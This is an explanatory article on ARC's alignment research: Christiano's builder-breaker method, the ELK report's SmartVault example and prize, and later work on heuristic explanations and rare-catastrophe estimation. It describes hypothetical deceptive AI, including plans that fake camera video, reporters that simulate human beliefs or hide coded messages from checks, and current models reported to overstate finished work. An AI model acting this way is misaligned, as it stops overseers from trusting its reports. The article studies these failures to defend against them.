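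A commenter asked why people wouldn't notice that the description didn't help predict the things they cared about, and have the AI look for another. This might well be part of a fix, and Christiano agreed that there were many obvious things to try. But people can check predictions only against what they can observe, and the original worry was about events they can't see. ARC studies this problem in its work on eliciting latent knowledge.

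### How the search could end

If every known method fails and Christiano can't think of a new one, he reexamines the failure stories. A story may contradict itself, as the physics simulation did, or violate an assumption he is willing to make about the world. His example is the strategy-stealing assumption, which is roughly that people with aligned AI can copy whatever strategy a misaligned AI of similar ability would use to gain influence. He can then discard stories that violate the assumption, but any method he finds will depend on it.

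Christiano counts two outcomes as success. The better one is a precise algorithm for which nobody can tell a failure story, even after years of trying. This wouldn't prove the algorithm safe, and engineers would still have to build and test it. He expected that work to outweigh the theory by orders of magnitude. The other outcome is a simple hard case that shows why alignment might be impossible, or what extra facts about the world any working method would need. It makes sense to look for both. One commenter recalled advice from Nancy Lynch, a distributed computing theorist, that people trying to prove a task impossible should repeatedly switch to looking for an algorithm, since the task may be possible.

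In 2021 Christiano guessed there was a 25–50 percent chance of finding a method with no plausible failure story. He also thought there was about a 50 percent chance that no big theoretical insights were coming and only empirical work would matter, so he wanted theoretical and empirical work to continue in parallel. In *AMA*, a question-and-answer session from that spring, he put the chance of finding an algorithm that looks on paper like it should work at about 50-50, and added that most people around him were much more doubtful.

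His optimism came partly from the record of theoretical computer science and mathematics, where people surprisingly often either solve a problem or learn why they can't. He also pointed out that modern machine learning rests on simple algorithms that looked good on paper and then worked at scale. But he called these intuitions, and he listed feasibility among his biggest concerns about the approach. The much lower odds he gave in October 2026 were for ARC's current research plan, so the two forecasts aren't directly comparable.

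### Recognizing a failure without defining an agent

None of the three stories starts by defining an agent or a goal. The first needs only a search over plans and a way of rating them to produce the faked video, which is clearly a bad result even if we don't decide whether the system "wants" anything. The engineers in the previous section were stuck because they didn't know what pattern in a model's weights would count as a goal. A breaker can avoid this problem by inventing a model that misbehaves in an obvious way.

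The invented models can be very strange. Some simulate physics, and others only deduce conclusions from a list of axioms. Critics object that real networks don't learn such things, and they make much the same complaint about agent foundations. But Christiano doubts that a method would work on complicated reasoning if it fails on simple reasoning. A bigger, messier model is more likely to have some part with a convenient property, such as neurons that people can understand, but less likely to have that property throughout.

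This is a good reason to take the simple cases seriously. Still, a method might fail on an invented model but work on every network that anyone trains. A theorist who insists on the worst case would then reject a useful method. Christiano accepts that risk because he wants a method that doesn't rely on luck.

Doing without definitions is also easier for the breaker than for the builder, because one clear case of deception is enough to reject a method. To conclude that a surviving method is safe, people have to be confident about the unclear cases too, where the meaning of "strategically deceive" could matter. Christiano admits that his problem is very imprecise, though he thinks there is a precise one underneath. Ben Pace, reviewing the essay on the forum LessWrong, praised it for making clear which steps were technical and which were judgment calls, such as "plausible failure story" and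 "sufficiently doomed".

The breaker also borrows some ideas about agency. When Christiano was asked for the most important thing alignment researchers had learned in ten years, he suggested the arguments about learned optimizers, which the previous section called mesa-optimizers. A breaker can use these arguments without a theory of learned optimizers, but someone who had never come across them might miss many of the worst counterexamples.

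### The dispute over whether the failure is strange

The first version of *My research methodology* called egregious misalignment "an extreme and somewhat strange failure mode" that should be avoidable whatever the facts turned out to be. Yudkowsky found this bizarre. He wrote that he and Christiano agreed that such misalignment is the default result of optimizing for almost anything, even paperclips. The reasoning behind this is called instrumental convergence. An AI with almost any goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, can achieve it better if it has more resources and nobody can switch it off.

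Yudkowsky also worried that a newcomer at an AI company might read the phrase and conclude that a large model trained to please human raters would be fine unless somebody added special code to make it dangerous. He thought the failure was the default, because nobody could yet sketch code that would avoid it.

Christiano changed the wording but stood by what he had meant. He asked readers to imagine unzipping a malicious file that makes the computer record every keystroke and send it to a stranger. In one sense this happens by default, since software is insecure unless its developers work hard to secure it. It is still a strange thing for an unzipping program to do, and programmers should be able to rule it out whatever the facts about compression turn out to be. He told another commenter that if code he wrote began searching for ingenious ways to kill him, he would feel that he had made an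 avoidable mistake.

Another reader pointed out that most possible bridge designs would fall down, yet anyone could win money by betting that real bridges won't collapse the moment they are finished. Yudkowsky answered that this relies on somebody knowing how to design a bridge that stays up. Christiano didn't think bridges were like alignment in the relevant way. He saw no reason to expect that anyone could build a bridge that holds in the worst case, presumably because a heavy enough load will break any bridge. But no zip file, however cleverly written, should be able to take over a properly written program.

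The software comparison shows that a failure can be both the default and avoidable, but not that egregious misalignment is avoidable. Programmers know what an unzipping program should do and write its instructions themselves, whereas gradient descent produces a network's weights and nobody can say in full what the network should do. Yudkowsky was right that nobody had a method and that the original phrase could mislead people. But this doesn't rule out a method, and he allowed that someone could think the problem definitely solvable and still object to calling the failure strange.

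Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagreed about what happens if nobody finds a method. Christiano didn't accept that ordinary attempts to build useful AI will produce misalignment just because optimizing for almost anything does. He thought his greater hopes for new alignment techniques might account for 25–50 percent of the total risk. More of the disagreement arose because he thought developers were much more likely to get by with improvised measures until early AI systems had completely changed the situation.

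Today's models offer some evidence on this last point. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes systems that oversell their work, fail to mention problems, and claim to have finished when they clearly haven't, mostly on large tasks or tasks that are hard to check automatically. Nobody had to add special code for this, so the newcomer Yudkowsky imagined would have been wrong to expect training models to please raters to go smoothly. But a model can be sloppy and make its work look good without strategically deceiving people or resisting correction, so these failures don't settle whether egregious misalignment is the default.

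## Eliciting latent knowledge, worked through as a game

Christiano's failure stories kept leading to a situation in which an AI can predict what a camera will show, but the people responsible for the AI can't tell whether the camera shows what is really there. In December 2021 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) published its first technical report, *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), on how developers could train such an AI to report what it knows about events off camera.

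Chatbots already show a mild form of the problem. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) compares how two language models answered when asked what happens if you break a mirror. The weaker model answered that the mirror is broken, and the more advanced model answered that you get seven years of bad luck. A model that is better at predicting what people write can also be better at repeating their superstitions. People can correct this answer because they know that breaking a mirror doesn't cause bad luck, but ARC wanted a method for questions where the AI has information that people lack.

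### The vault

ARC's running example is the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond from thieves. Its owners can watch the room through a camera, but they can't operate the machinery well enough to stop a clever robber, so they train an AI to do it.

The main part of this AI is the predictor, which takes in the video so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs the video that the camera would record if the vault took those actions. As in Christiano's human feedback example, the AI then searches for the actions whose predicted video people would rate highest. When a plan is too complicated for anyone to follow, people can judge it only by the video, and a plan that swaps the diamond for a good fake produces a perfect video.

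The owners could add more cameras, perhaps some that watch each other. Christiano and colleagues think this is sensible but don't want to depend on it. A sophisticated enough plan might fool every sensor, and the owners would end up adding cameras to protect the diamond from their own AI.

Instead, the owners want to use the information already in the predictor's calculations. Suppose a plan ends with a robber putting a false picture in front of the camera. The predictor forecasts this picture correctly, which it could hardly do unless its calculations somewhere reflected the trick. So the owners add a second output to the network, called the reporter, which draws on those calculations to answer questions in ordinary language. They could ask "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" and throw out any plan for which the answer was no, without needing to understand how the theft worked.

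### Two ways to answer a question

To argue that a training method produces a dishonest reporter, the breaker has to say how the predictor works. In ARC's test case it uses a Bayes net, which is a diagram of what depends on what. Each node stands for something that can vary, such as whether a robber gets in or what the camera shows. An arrow from one node to another means that the second depends on the first. Each node also has a probability for each of its values, given the values of its "parents", the nodes with arrows leading to it. Multiplying these gives the probability of any complete state of affairs:

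P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

Inference means fixing the nodes one has observed and working out how probable this makes the values of the others.

Even a tiny net shows how good inference can lead someone to a false belief. Suppose the owner thinks there is a 1 in 10 chance that a robber takes the diamond tonight, that 1 robber in 100 could cover up the theft with a false picture, and that the camera is otherwise accurate. The owner then sees a diamond on the screen:

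P(stolen | diamond on screen) = (0.1 × 0.01) / (0.1 × 0.01 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 0.001

The owner is right to feel safe, given what they know. But a predictor that has tracked all the robber's actions might assign theft a probability close to 1 and still predict that the screen will show a diamond.

ARC assumes that people also reason with a Bayes net, but one with different nodes. The human's net might have a single node for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in the robber's bag". The predictor's net might have a node for every point in space, whose value is whatever is at that point. An honest reporter would search those nodes for the diamond, then check which value of the human's node matches its location. ARC calls this reporter the direct translator.

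Training might also produce a human simulator. This reporter takes only the video and the actions from the predictor, then does inference in the human net to work out what people would believe if they saw them. Here is how both reporters would answer "Is the diamond still in the vault?"

| What happens | What people conclude | Direct translator | Human simulator | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
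| A trap stops the robber | It is there | Yes | Yes | Included |
| The robber carries the diamond out in plain view | It is gone | No | No | Included |
| The robber clumsily hangs a photograph over the camera and takes the diamond | It is gone | No | No | Included |
| The robber feeds the camera a perfect false picture and takes the diamond | It is there | No | Yes | Left out |

The builder first proposes training the reporter only on easy questions. A weak AI runs the vault, so people can tell exactly what happened, and their answers become the training labels. The last row is left out of the training data because nobody could label it reliably. The builder hopes that a reporter trained on the other rows will answer honestly on the last row too, since the predictor has already computed what is happening and translating that may be the most natural way for the reporter to answer.

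But nothing in the data favours that outcome. If y(x) is the human label for case x, and ℓ measures how far an answer is from the label, the loss of a reporter R is

L(R) = Σₓ ℓ(R(x), y(x))

The sum covers only the cases in the training data, where both reporters give the same answers, so they have the same loss. If people mislabel a case, the human simulator has the lower loss, because it makes the same mistake. Christiano and colleagues mostly assume no such errors, which helps the builder.

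Nobody knows which reporter gradient descent would find, and it could well be the direct translator. A method that has to work in the worst case can't rely on getting the direct translator, so the breaker wins the round. If the reporter were a human simulator, the search for highly rated plans would again favour plans that fool people.

Christiano and colleagues don't expect real networks to do inference in a tidy Bayes net, but a network could reason this way about some things, and that is enough for a counterexample. They found similar counterexamples in the other simple test cases they tried.

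### What a counterexample has to show

The last row of the table is a clear failure because it meets the three conditions that ARC sets for a counterexample:

- The model understands the question. It is enough if the model can predict how people would answer all sorts of hypothetical questions that clarify the words.
- Its answer is unambiguously wrong. Usually this means that the question is about something concrete that people easily understand, such as whether a diamond is in a room.
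- The model knows that the answer is wrong. The clearest case is a model that correctly predicts the effects of an event while denying that the event happened.

These conditions don't refer to the model's goals. Christiano and colleagues deliberately ask about objective facts in the outside world, as opposed to what an AI is "trying" to do or whether it is "lying". If the owners learn that the diamond will be gone, they can reject the plan without knowing whether the AI has goals.

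ARC explicitly sets aside problems that researchers in agent foundations thought had to be solved first, including clarifying the concept of agency, working out a decision theory, and dealing with the complexity of human values. Christiano and colleagues think some of these will probably come up again during work on ELK, but that it is easier to say what a solution should look like once a concrete case calls for one.

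"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" still relies on the word "know" without formally defining it. It uses informal signs instead, such as a feature of the model's calculations that reliably tracks where the diamond is and lowers the model's loss. These signs are meant to settle only clear cases. The paper postpones the disputed cases because every method it considers already fails in a case where, according to the paper, nobody would seriously dispute that the model knew better.

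In the comments on the Alignment Research Center's post *ARC's first technical report*, Charlie Steiner argued that what counts as "the same diamond" depends on details of how people model the world, and that optimization might find cases where those details matter. Ramana Kumar doubted that the diamond's presence could be unambiguous if people might be unable to determine it from any set of observations. One of ARC's researchers replied that they had no precise definition of "no ambiguity" either. But it is easy to invent a simple world in which the diamond is plainly gone and nothing people could do would reveal it. That answer is good enough for rejecting a method, which is all ARC had needed to do so far.

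### Better labels

The builder next looks for labels that are right even when an observer would be wrong. A trusted person operates the vault and tries to fool the people watching. The operator supplies the labels, because they know what the plan was.

Suppose people could think of 100 weaknesses in the camera's software. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and makes a plan that exploits number 9. An observer thinks of 12, 17 and 90, finds that the operator used none of them, and concludes that the diamond is safe. A reporter that imitates this observer also wrongly answers that the diamond is safe, while the direct translator answers correctly.

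So the breaker invents a better human simulator, which does the best inference it can in the human net, like an observer patient enough to check all 100 weaknesses. This simulator misses the operator's trick only when the predictor misses it too, and then the direct translator is also wrong, so neither has an advantage in training. Later, though, the vault's AI might use a fact about transistors that no human knows to corrupt the computer's memory under conditions that look harmless, and the human simulator would report that nothing was wrong.

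The builder can respond by teaching people about transistors. AI assistants could suggest hypotheses, run experiments and explain the results until people understood the world well enough to label these cases too. Iterated amplification and debate, from the previous section, are ways to train such assistants. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that these methods work perfectly and that the assistants are honest.

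The remaining problem is that improving the human net may cost too much. Gradient descent finds whatever predicts well, whether or not anybody can understand it. People and their assistants have to improve the human net through steps that somebody understands, which may be more expensive. Christiano and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. A model that could explain why a protein folds as it does might cost far more to train than a better version of AlphaFold. Since the method has to be competitive, the developers may run out of budget before people have learned everything the predictor knows. The breaker's reporter then does inference in the best net that people could reach within the budget, and fails to report any tampering that depends on what they had not yet learned.

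Developers could try to close this gap with imitative generalization, Christiano's third example. They would search directly for the change to the human net that would let people predict the video best. If they used as much computation as the predictor's training did, they might find a net as good as the predictor's, and people could use it to label the hard cases.

### When the best net has no diamonds in it

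The builder hopes that this search will add nodes for transistors and leave "diamond" and "robber" as they were. In the worst case, the best net has no nodes for diamonds or robbers. People who adopted it could predict the video extremely well without knowing how to say whether the diamond was in the room. ARC calls this an ontology mismatch, where an ontology is the set of things that a description of the world refers to.

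Christiano had already imagined a description of the world that mentions only atoms. He and his colleagues find this picture useful but doubt the real problem will be so neat. An AI might instead make long-range predictions from alien principles about how societies work, without representing what any individual believes. They worry most about AI thinking that differs from human thought in ways too messy to call higher-level or lower-level. Researchers can recognize some of the calculations inside a large language model but can't recognize many others, and models may get harder to understand as they become more capable than people.

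The builder may not have lost, even if people can't learn what the predictor knows within the budget. Christiano and colleagues argue that people might still be able to check the reporter, because understanding a model you already have may be much easier than discovering it. They imagine aliens who are simulating our universe and give us the program, with enough computing power to run it. Working out its rules ourselves might have taken tens of thousands of years. But we could watch ourselves walking around in the simulation, and might need only a few years to match its parts to the things we know. Once we had the right match, it might be obvious that it was right.

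Christiano and colleagues admit that this hope isn't a method. They want to describe how people would recognize the right match for any net they might receive. ARC calls this task ontology identification, and many researchers had described similar problems over the previous ten years. It covers only part of ELK, since a predictor trained by gradient descent might also contain learned optimizers. In 2021 they couldn't say whether it made up 50 percent or 5 percent of the remaining difficulty.

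### Penalties on the reporter

If labels can't separate the two reporters, the builder can look inside them. A regularizer is a penalty that developers add to the loss for some feature they don't want:

L(R) + λ · C(R)

C(R) measures the feature, and λ sets how much it counts. Both reporters have the same L, so training favours the one with the lower C. The builder needs a penalty that is always lower for the direct translator.

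Penalizing complexity favors the direct translator only while it is simpler than the human simulator. It may well be simpler at first, because the human simulator has to contain the whole human model of the world, whereas the direct translator needs only a recipe for finding each human concept in the predictor's net. But the human simulator's length is fixed by the human net, while the recipe can get longer as the predictor's net grows and becomes less like the human one. Suppose the predictor reasons about fundamental physics and someone asks how many people are in the room. The direct translator has to get from fields to atoms, then to molecules, then to solid bodies before it can count anyone. If the recipe gets long enough, the penalty selects the human simulator. Christiano and colleagues concede that this example isn't very realistic, and that nobody could add layers of physics forever.

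The builder could penalize computation time instead. The human simulator has to do inference in the human net to answer even one question, while the direct translator may be able to look up something the predictor has already computed. But if the predictor's net has 10¹³ nodes, the lookup can also be slow. The breaker must also assume that the training questions don't require very hard inference from the human simulator. Some inference problems, such as reading an encrypted message without the key, are practically impossible, but neither reporter could solve those. Christiano and colleagues thought this counterexample left more hope than the earlier ones, because someone might still design a set of questions that the direct translator could answer faster.

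Another idea uses the order of the predictor's computation. The predictor generates the video last, and the human simulator needs that video, while the direct translator needs only the facts behind it. The builder therefore penalizes a reporter for all the computation the predictor has to do before the reporter can answer. Suppose a robber puts a fake screen in front of the camera and takes the diamond, and the screen tears long afterwards. The direct translator can answer that the diamond is gone as soon as the predictor has computed that the theft will happen. The human simulator can't answer until the predictor has also computed whether the screen will tear.

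The breaker answers with a more careful robber, who first makes sure that the camera will always show a diamond and then steals it only if nobody can detect the theft. After the tampering, it's clear that people will believe the diamond is there, even though it's still unclear whether the robber will take it. A reporter can save time by answering "yes" as soon as it can tell either that the diamond will be there or that people will believe it is. If this shortcut ever helps in training, the penalty favours a reporter that conceals the kind of theft it should reveal.

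The builder might also penalize reporters that work with many different predictors. The direct translator is specific to one predictor, and gives nonsense if the way that predictor represents a diamond changes. The human simulator needs little more than the video, so it would work with a huge number of predictors. But the breaker can describe a human simulator that first checks for one particular predictor and answers with nonsense if it finds a different one. This reporter works with only one predictor, so it avoids the penalty. It has to store a description of that predictor, but the description could be short even if the net is enormous, just as a few physical laws can govern a vast number of atoms.

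Finally, the builder can reward consistency across many cases. Suppose two cases have almost the same actions and video, but people can see the tampering in only one of them. If the reporter answers that tampering occurred in that case but not in the other, people have reason to suspect that it is a human simulator. The breaker then needs a reporter that looks consistent on every check people can apply. With enough randomly chosen cases, this might take more computation than answering honestly. Christiano and colleagues suspect that in some possible worlds cheating still takes less computation, because the difficulty of passing the checks depends mostly on the human net and not on the size of the predictor. They call this argument "very far from watertight".

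Each counterexample added an assumption about how bad the world could be. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) collects these assumptions in *Prizes for ELK proposals* and asks for methods that would work if all of them were true. It assumes that the predictor's net is arbitrarily large but has a short description, that translating it takes an arbitrarily large amount of computation, that inference in the human net is easy, and that after some kinds of tampering no further action would reveal that anything was wrong. Nobody has shown that a real network would be like this, and ARC doesn't claim that one will.

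### The 2022 prize

ARC offered between $5,000 and $50,000 for new training methods, with a deadline in mid-February 2022. An entry could win without solving ELK if it survived all the counterexamples on the list, so that the breaker would have to assume something new to defeat it. ARC suspected that better data wouldn't be enough and that a good method would have to depend on the structure of the model. The post *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* says the contest existed mostly to find researchers ARC might hire.

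In the first round, ARC evaluated 30 proposals from 25 people and awarded $70,000 to eight of them, according to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners*. Holden Karnofsky would have received another $15,000 but was on ARC's board. Jacob Hilton, later ARC's executive director, was one of the winners.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* reports a final count of 197 proposals. ARC awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. Nobody won $50,000. ARC was surprised by the number and quality of the entries, but most explored approaches it had also considered.

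The entries forced the breaker to come up with new counterexamples. The most popular winning idea was to reward the reporter for giving answers that help another AI, for example to guess the predictor's internal state. Honest answers seem to contain a lot of useful information in a simple form. But the reporter could hide a message in its choice of words. If the developers prevented this, it could still hide one in its answers to questions that people can't check, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. Developers could leave out such irrelevant questions, but whenever tampering is possible, there will be relevant facts that people can't determine from the video.

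Sam Marks, who won $20,000 in the first round, proposed that small changes in the world should lead to small changes in the reporter's answers. For example, in a series of thefts, the robber could put up a false screen in one second, then half a second, then a quarter, until it goes up between two frames of the video and people can no longer see it happen. At that point the human simulator switches from "the diamond is gone" to "the diamond is there", while the direct translator's answers barely change. This works only if the predictor represents similar states of the world in similar ways. A predictor might instead store its beliefs as sentences, where adding the word "not" barely changes the text but reverses the meaning. The direct translator's answers would then jump as well.

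Abram Demski, a co-author of *Embedded Agency*, also won a prize. He proposed making the smallest change to the predictor's state that would change one of the reporter's answers, then rerunning the predictor's later calculations and checking whether the reporter's other answers still made sense. ARC's counterexample is a reporter that checks one part of the predictor's state for interference, treats any it finds as a coded description of an imaginary situation, and gives the answers people would expect in that situation. The smallest change is then one that inserts such a code, and the reporter's answers are consistent even though none comes from the predictor's knowledge of the diamond.

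Other winners suggested training a series of reporters for gradually more powerful predictors. ARC compares this to a common hope among machine learning researchers that a system trained to be honest early on will stay honest, because staying honest takes only small adjustments. The breaker supposes that the predictor starts to use a completely new way of predicting. At first this has little influence on its forecasts, but an honest reporter would need an entirely new translation for it. Adding a human simulator for the new part could be simpler, so the final reporter might be honest about some things and not about others.

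### What happened by the end of 2022

In December 2021 Christiano and colleagues hoped that by the end of 2022 they would either be much closer to solving ELK or understand much better what made it difficult. Christiano thought there was perhaps a 50 percent chance that ELK has a worst-case solution, and a 25 percent chance of major progress within a year that changed their picture of the problem. After the contest, one of ARC's researchers thought there was maybe a one in three chance of solving the whole problem. By then ARC had worked on it for about nine months and had mostly ruled out a simple trick that would solve it, but hadn't found any fundamental obstacle.

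By November the Alignment Research Center (ARC) was trying a different approach. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes finding out why the predictor normally expects the camera to show a diamond, then checking whether the same explanation holds in a new case. If a robber has replaced the diamond with a fake, the camera will still appear to show a diamond, but for a different reason. This approach doesn't require finding a penalty that makes gradient descent prefer an honest reporter.

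By the end of the year, ARC had found neither a solution nor a hard case that explained why there couldn't be one. It had a new approach, but this relied on a notion of "explanation" that ARC couldn't yet define adequately. Even with a definition, someone would have to find the explanations inside a trained network, and ARC thought there was a good chance that this would be impossible.

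## Explaining a model's behaviour from its weights

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) went on to focus its research on the notion of "explanation" that it couldn't yet define. It now describes most of the training methods in the ELK report as alternatives it no longer pursues. The report's counterexamples suggest why, since for every method the builder proposed, the breaker could describe a dishonest reporter that the method might produce. An explanation of the predictor itself would be useful whichever reporter training produced.

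ELK was also hard to turn into experiments. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center*, written by a physicist, says that ELK made sense as philosophy but that it was hard to imagine how to test it on current models. The newer work has led to problems that people can check on a computer, though ARC found a good way to pose them only in 2025.

### Estimates without proofs

Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, asked whether there is a general way to estimate a mathematical quantity by reasoning about it when nobody can prove the answer. For any two uncertain quantities X and Y,

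E[XY] = E[X] · E[Y] + Cov(X, Y)

where E means the average and the covariance, Cov, measures how far X and Y rise and fall together. The presumption of independence sets the covariance to zero until someone points out a reason why it shouldn't be.

Twin primes are a good example. These are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. The prime number theorem implies that about 1 in every ln n numbers near n is prime. If n and n + 2 are prime independently of each other, both are prime about 1/(ln n)² of the time. Adding this up for every n below a million gives about 6,250 pairs. The sum grows without limit as the range increases, so by the same argument there should be infinitely many twin primes, which nobody has proved.

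There are actually 8,169 pairs below a million. The estimate is too low because whether n is prime and whether n + 2 is prime are connected, and anyone who notices a connection can revise the estimate. Every prime except 2 is odd, and if n is odd, so is n + 2. Independence gives a 1 in 4 chance that both numbers are odd, but the actual chance is 1 in 2, so the estimate should double to about 12,500. Neither number can be a multiple of 3 either, apart from 3 itself. This leaves 1/3 of all n, where independence would leave 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, so the estimate falls by a quarter to about 9,370. Making the same correction for every larger prime gives about 8,250, within 1 percent of the actual count.

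The first correction was valid but made the estimate worse, so finding part of the structure doesn't guarantee a better estimate.

ARC calls this kind of argument a heuristic explanation. Unlike a proof, it is open to revision when someone points out more structure. It also differs from a sample average. If you checked 10,000 random numbers below a million, you would find about 82 that begin a twin prime pair, and you could multiply by 100 to estimate the total. That estimate would typically be off by about 11 percent, and it wouldn't explain why twin primes are as common as they are.

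The Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* explains why ARC doesn't just look for proofs about networks. A proof has to allow for every way the parts of a network might interact, including interactions irrelevant to the behaviour being explained. It is also very hard to prove that something has no structure. Almost everyone expects a tenth of the digits of π to be zeros, because nothing seems to favour any digit, but nobody has been able to prove it.

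People who study neural networks already reason this way. If they find a neuron that detects curves in images and feeds another curve detector in a later layer, they conclude that the first helps to drive the second. Strictly, they should rule out an "anti-curve detector" elsewhere that cancels the first one's effect, but they assume there isn't one unless somebody finds it.

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), by Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal, Lawrence Chan and colleagues, with support from ARC, showed that the strict approach involves a trade-off between the length of a proof and the strength of its guarantee. The researchers trained a small transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, to pick the largest of several numbers, and proved lower limits on its accuracy in several ways. Checking every possible input gives the best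 limit but the longest proof. The shortest proof gives a limit of 0 percent, which holds for any network. Between these extremes, proofs that used more of the network's structure gave a better limit for their length.

This supports the idea that understanding a network makes it easier to verify. But as the proofs got shorter, the best limits got much looser, because the total had to include the worst case for every ignored interaction. Gabriel Wu, then visiting ARC, wrote a heuristic explanation of the same network that estimated these interactions instead of bounding them. His estimates had no guarantee, but they were much closer to the network's true accuracy than the proven limits were.

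### How much an explanation leaves unexplained

Researchers who let a computer search for explanations need some way to score them. ARC proposed surprise accounting, which measures how surprising a behaviour still is once one has the explanation, and adds the cost of the explanation itself:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise of the behaviour given the explanation

Both parts are measured in bits. An event with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p), so a fair coin landing heads has a surprise of 1 bit. The two parts correspond roughly to the length of a proof and the looseness of the limit it proves. Because they share a unit, one can add them and compare explanations by their totals.

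ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs. The circuit looks random, yet it outputs TRUE for all 2⁸ = 256 possible inputs. Here are four attempts to explain this:

| What one notices | Explanation | Behaviour given the explanation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 bits | 256 bits | 256 bits |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 bit | 106.25 bits | 107.25 bits |
| The NOT gates in the two halves also follow a pattern | 16 bits | 91.17 bits | 107.17 bits |
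| Each AND in one half also matches an OR in the other | 23 bits | 0 bits | 23 bits |

An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three quarters of the time, so the second row has 256 × log₂(1/0.75) bits left to explain. The pattern of NOT gates barely lowers the total, because it takes 15 more bits to describe and makes TRUE only slightly more likely. The last row leaves nothing to explain, because one half of the circuit is the exact negation of the other, and "A or not A" is always true.

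The example also suggests that once the total surprise matches the amount of selection that went into producing the behaviour, there is no reason to expect a better explanation. Whoever built the circuit chose one half at random and then copied and negated it, so there was no more structure to find. If a network has memorized a list of facts, the list would likewise be a good enough explanation as long as no other explanation has a lower total surprise.

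Surprise accounting has remained an informal method with many missing details. In *Low probability estimation*, a talk hosted by the safety organisation FAR.AI, Hilton (2025) says that ARC's researchers made some progress with measures like this but found it confusing to say why an explanation should satisfy them. The researchers have since turned to judging an explanation by what it lets someone calculate.

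### Competing with sampling

The usual way to find out how often a network does something is to run it on random inputs and count. In 2025 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) set itself the goal of doing at least as well by reasoning from the weights. *Competing with sampling* presents this goal as ARC's first concrete standard for judging whether its estimates were good enough.

The estimates have to be "mechanistic", a word that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) can't define exactly. Roughly, the rule is never to assume that unexamined cases resemble examined ones. ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) illustrates the rule with the problem of finding what share of the whole numbers up to 2³⁰, a little over a billion, have an even number of prime factors. Repeated factors count, so 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three.

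Let λ(i) be +1 if i has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. We want to estimate the average of λ(i) over the whole range. Suppose someone checks 1,000 of the numbers and finds that λ is +1 for 520 of them and −1 for the other 480. These 1,000 values add up to 40.

- The sampling estimate divides by the number of cases checked: 40/1,000 = 0.04. This means that 52 percent of all numbers up to 2³⁰ have an even number of prime factors.
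- The mechanistic estimate divides by the full range: 40/2³⁰, or about 0.00000004. The share is then almost exactly 50 percent.

The mechanistic estimate assumes that λ is +1 about half the time and that its value at one number gives no information about its value at another, so the 1,000 known values don't affect the estimate for the rest. The sampling estimate extrapolates from an excess of 40 to a billion other numbers, although chance alone would often produce an excess that large.

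One can choose the 1,000 numbers at random and still have a mechanistic estimate, as long as one doesn't treat them as representative. But the method can be very inaccurate. Suppose a network outputs 1 on all of the hundred inputs someone tries, and nobody has explained why. A mechanistic estimator that started from an average of 0 would then give an estimate of 100 divided by the number of possible inputs, which is practically zero. Sampling would give an estimate of 1, which is probably about right. ARC expects that in a case like this there is a short explanation of why the output is always 1, and that the estimator would do well if someone supplied it.

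The matching sampling principle (MSP) is ARC's conjecture that this is always possible. Suppose a network M with weights θ takes two inputs, c and x, and the task is to estimate its average output over random x for a given c. The principle holds that for every architecture M there is an estimator G, and for every choice of weights θ there is an explanation π no longer than a constant times the length of θ, such that for every tolerance ε > 0:

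1. G runs in time O(Time(M_θ)/ε²), about as long as it takes to run the network on 1/ε² inputs.
2. The error of G, averaged over random c, is no larger than that of 1/ε² random samples:

   E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x[M_θ(c, x)]]

3. G is mechanistic.

Without the second input c, there would be only one average to estimate, so π could consist of the answer and G could copy it out. Because c can take a huge number of values, a short explanation can't list the answer for each one and has to contain something that helps with all of them.

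The conjecture is plausible because anything sampling can detect should have a cause that reasoning can use. For example, a circuit with 100 input bits might have an average output that looks as if it should be 0.5 but is really 0.49. Detecting the difference by sampling takes about 10,000 runs. Perhaps the difference arises because several gates reuse the same inputs. Given an explanation that includes this fact, G could calculate the difference without running the circuit. Or perhaps only the first 10 bits matter, and the output happens to be 1 for 49 percent of their 1,024 combinations. The explanation then only needs to include the fact that the other 90 bits don't matter, and G can check the 1,024 cases directly. With time for only 512 of them, G would do only slightly better than sampling. ARC therefore asks estimators only to match sampling in general, but hopes they will do far better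 on trained networks, which contain a lot of structure.

An explanation is useful only if someone can find it. ARC therefore has a second version of the principle, which it calls "train and explain". In this version, every training algorithm should have a matching explaining algorithm that builds up π as the weights change and takes at most a constant multiple of the training time. The explanation could be as large as the network and just as hard for people to read, since only the estimator has to use it. Whether such explanations always exist is a separate dispute.

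### Catastrophes too rare to sample

ARC mainly uses these estimates for low probability estimation. Given a model, a distribution of inputs, and a test for catastrophic outputs, the task is to estimate how often the model would fail the test when failures are too rare to appear in a sample. A developer who runs a model a billion times will probably see no failures if the true rate is one in ten billion. The rate still matters because a change in the inputs could make failures far more common.

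Suppose the test flags an output only when three conditions all hold. Each holds for one input in a million, and someone who understands the model and the inputs can see that the three are independent. The probability of a catastrophe is then

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸

Finding this out by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs. Estimating each of the three conditions separately takes about a million runs, or three million altogether, so knowing one fact about the structure reduces the number of runs by a factor of several hundred billion.

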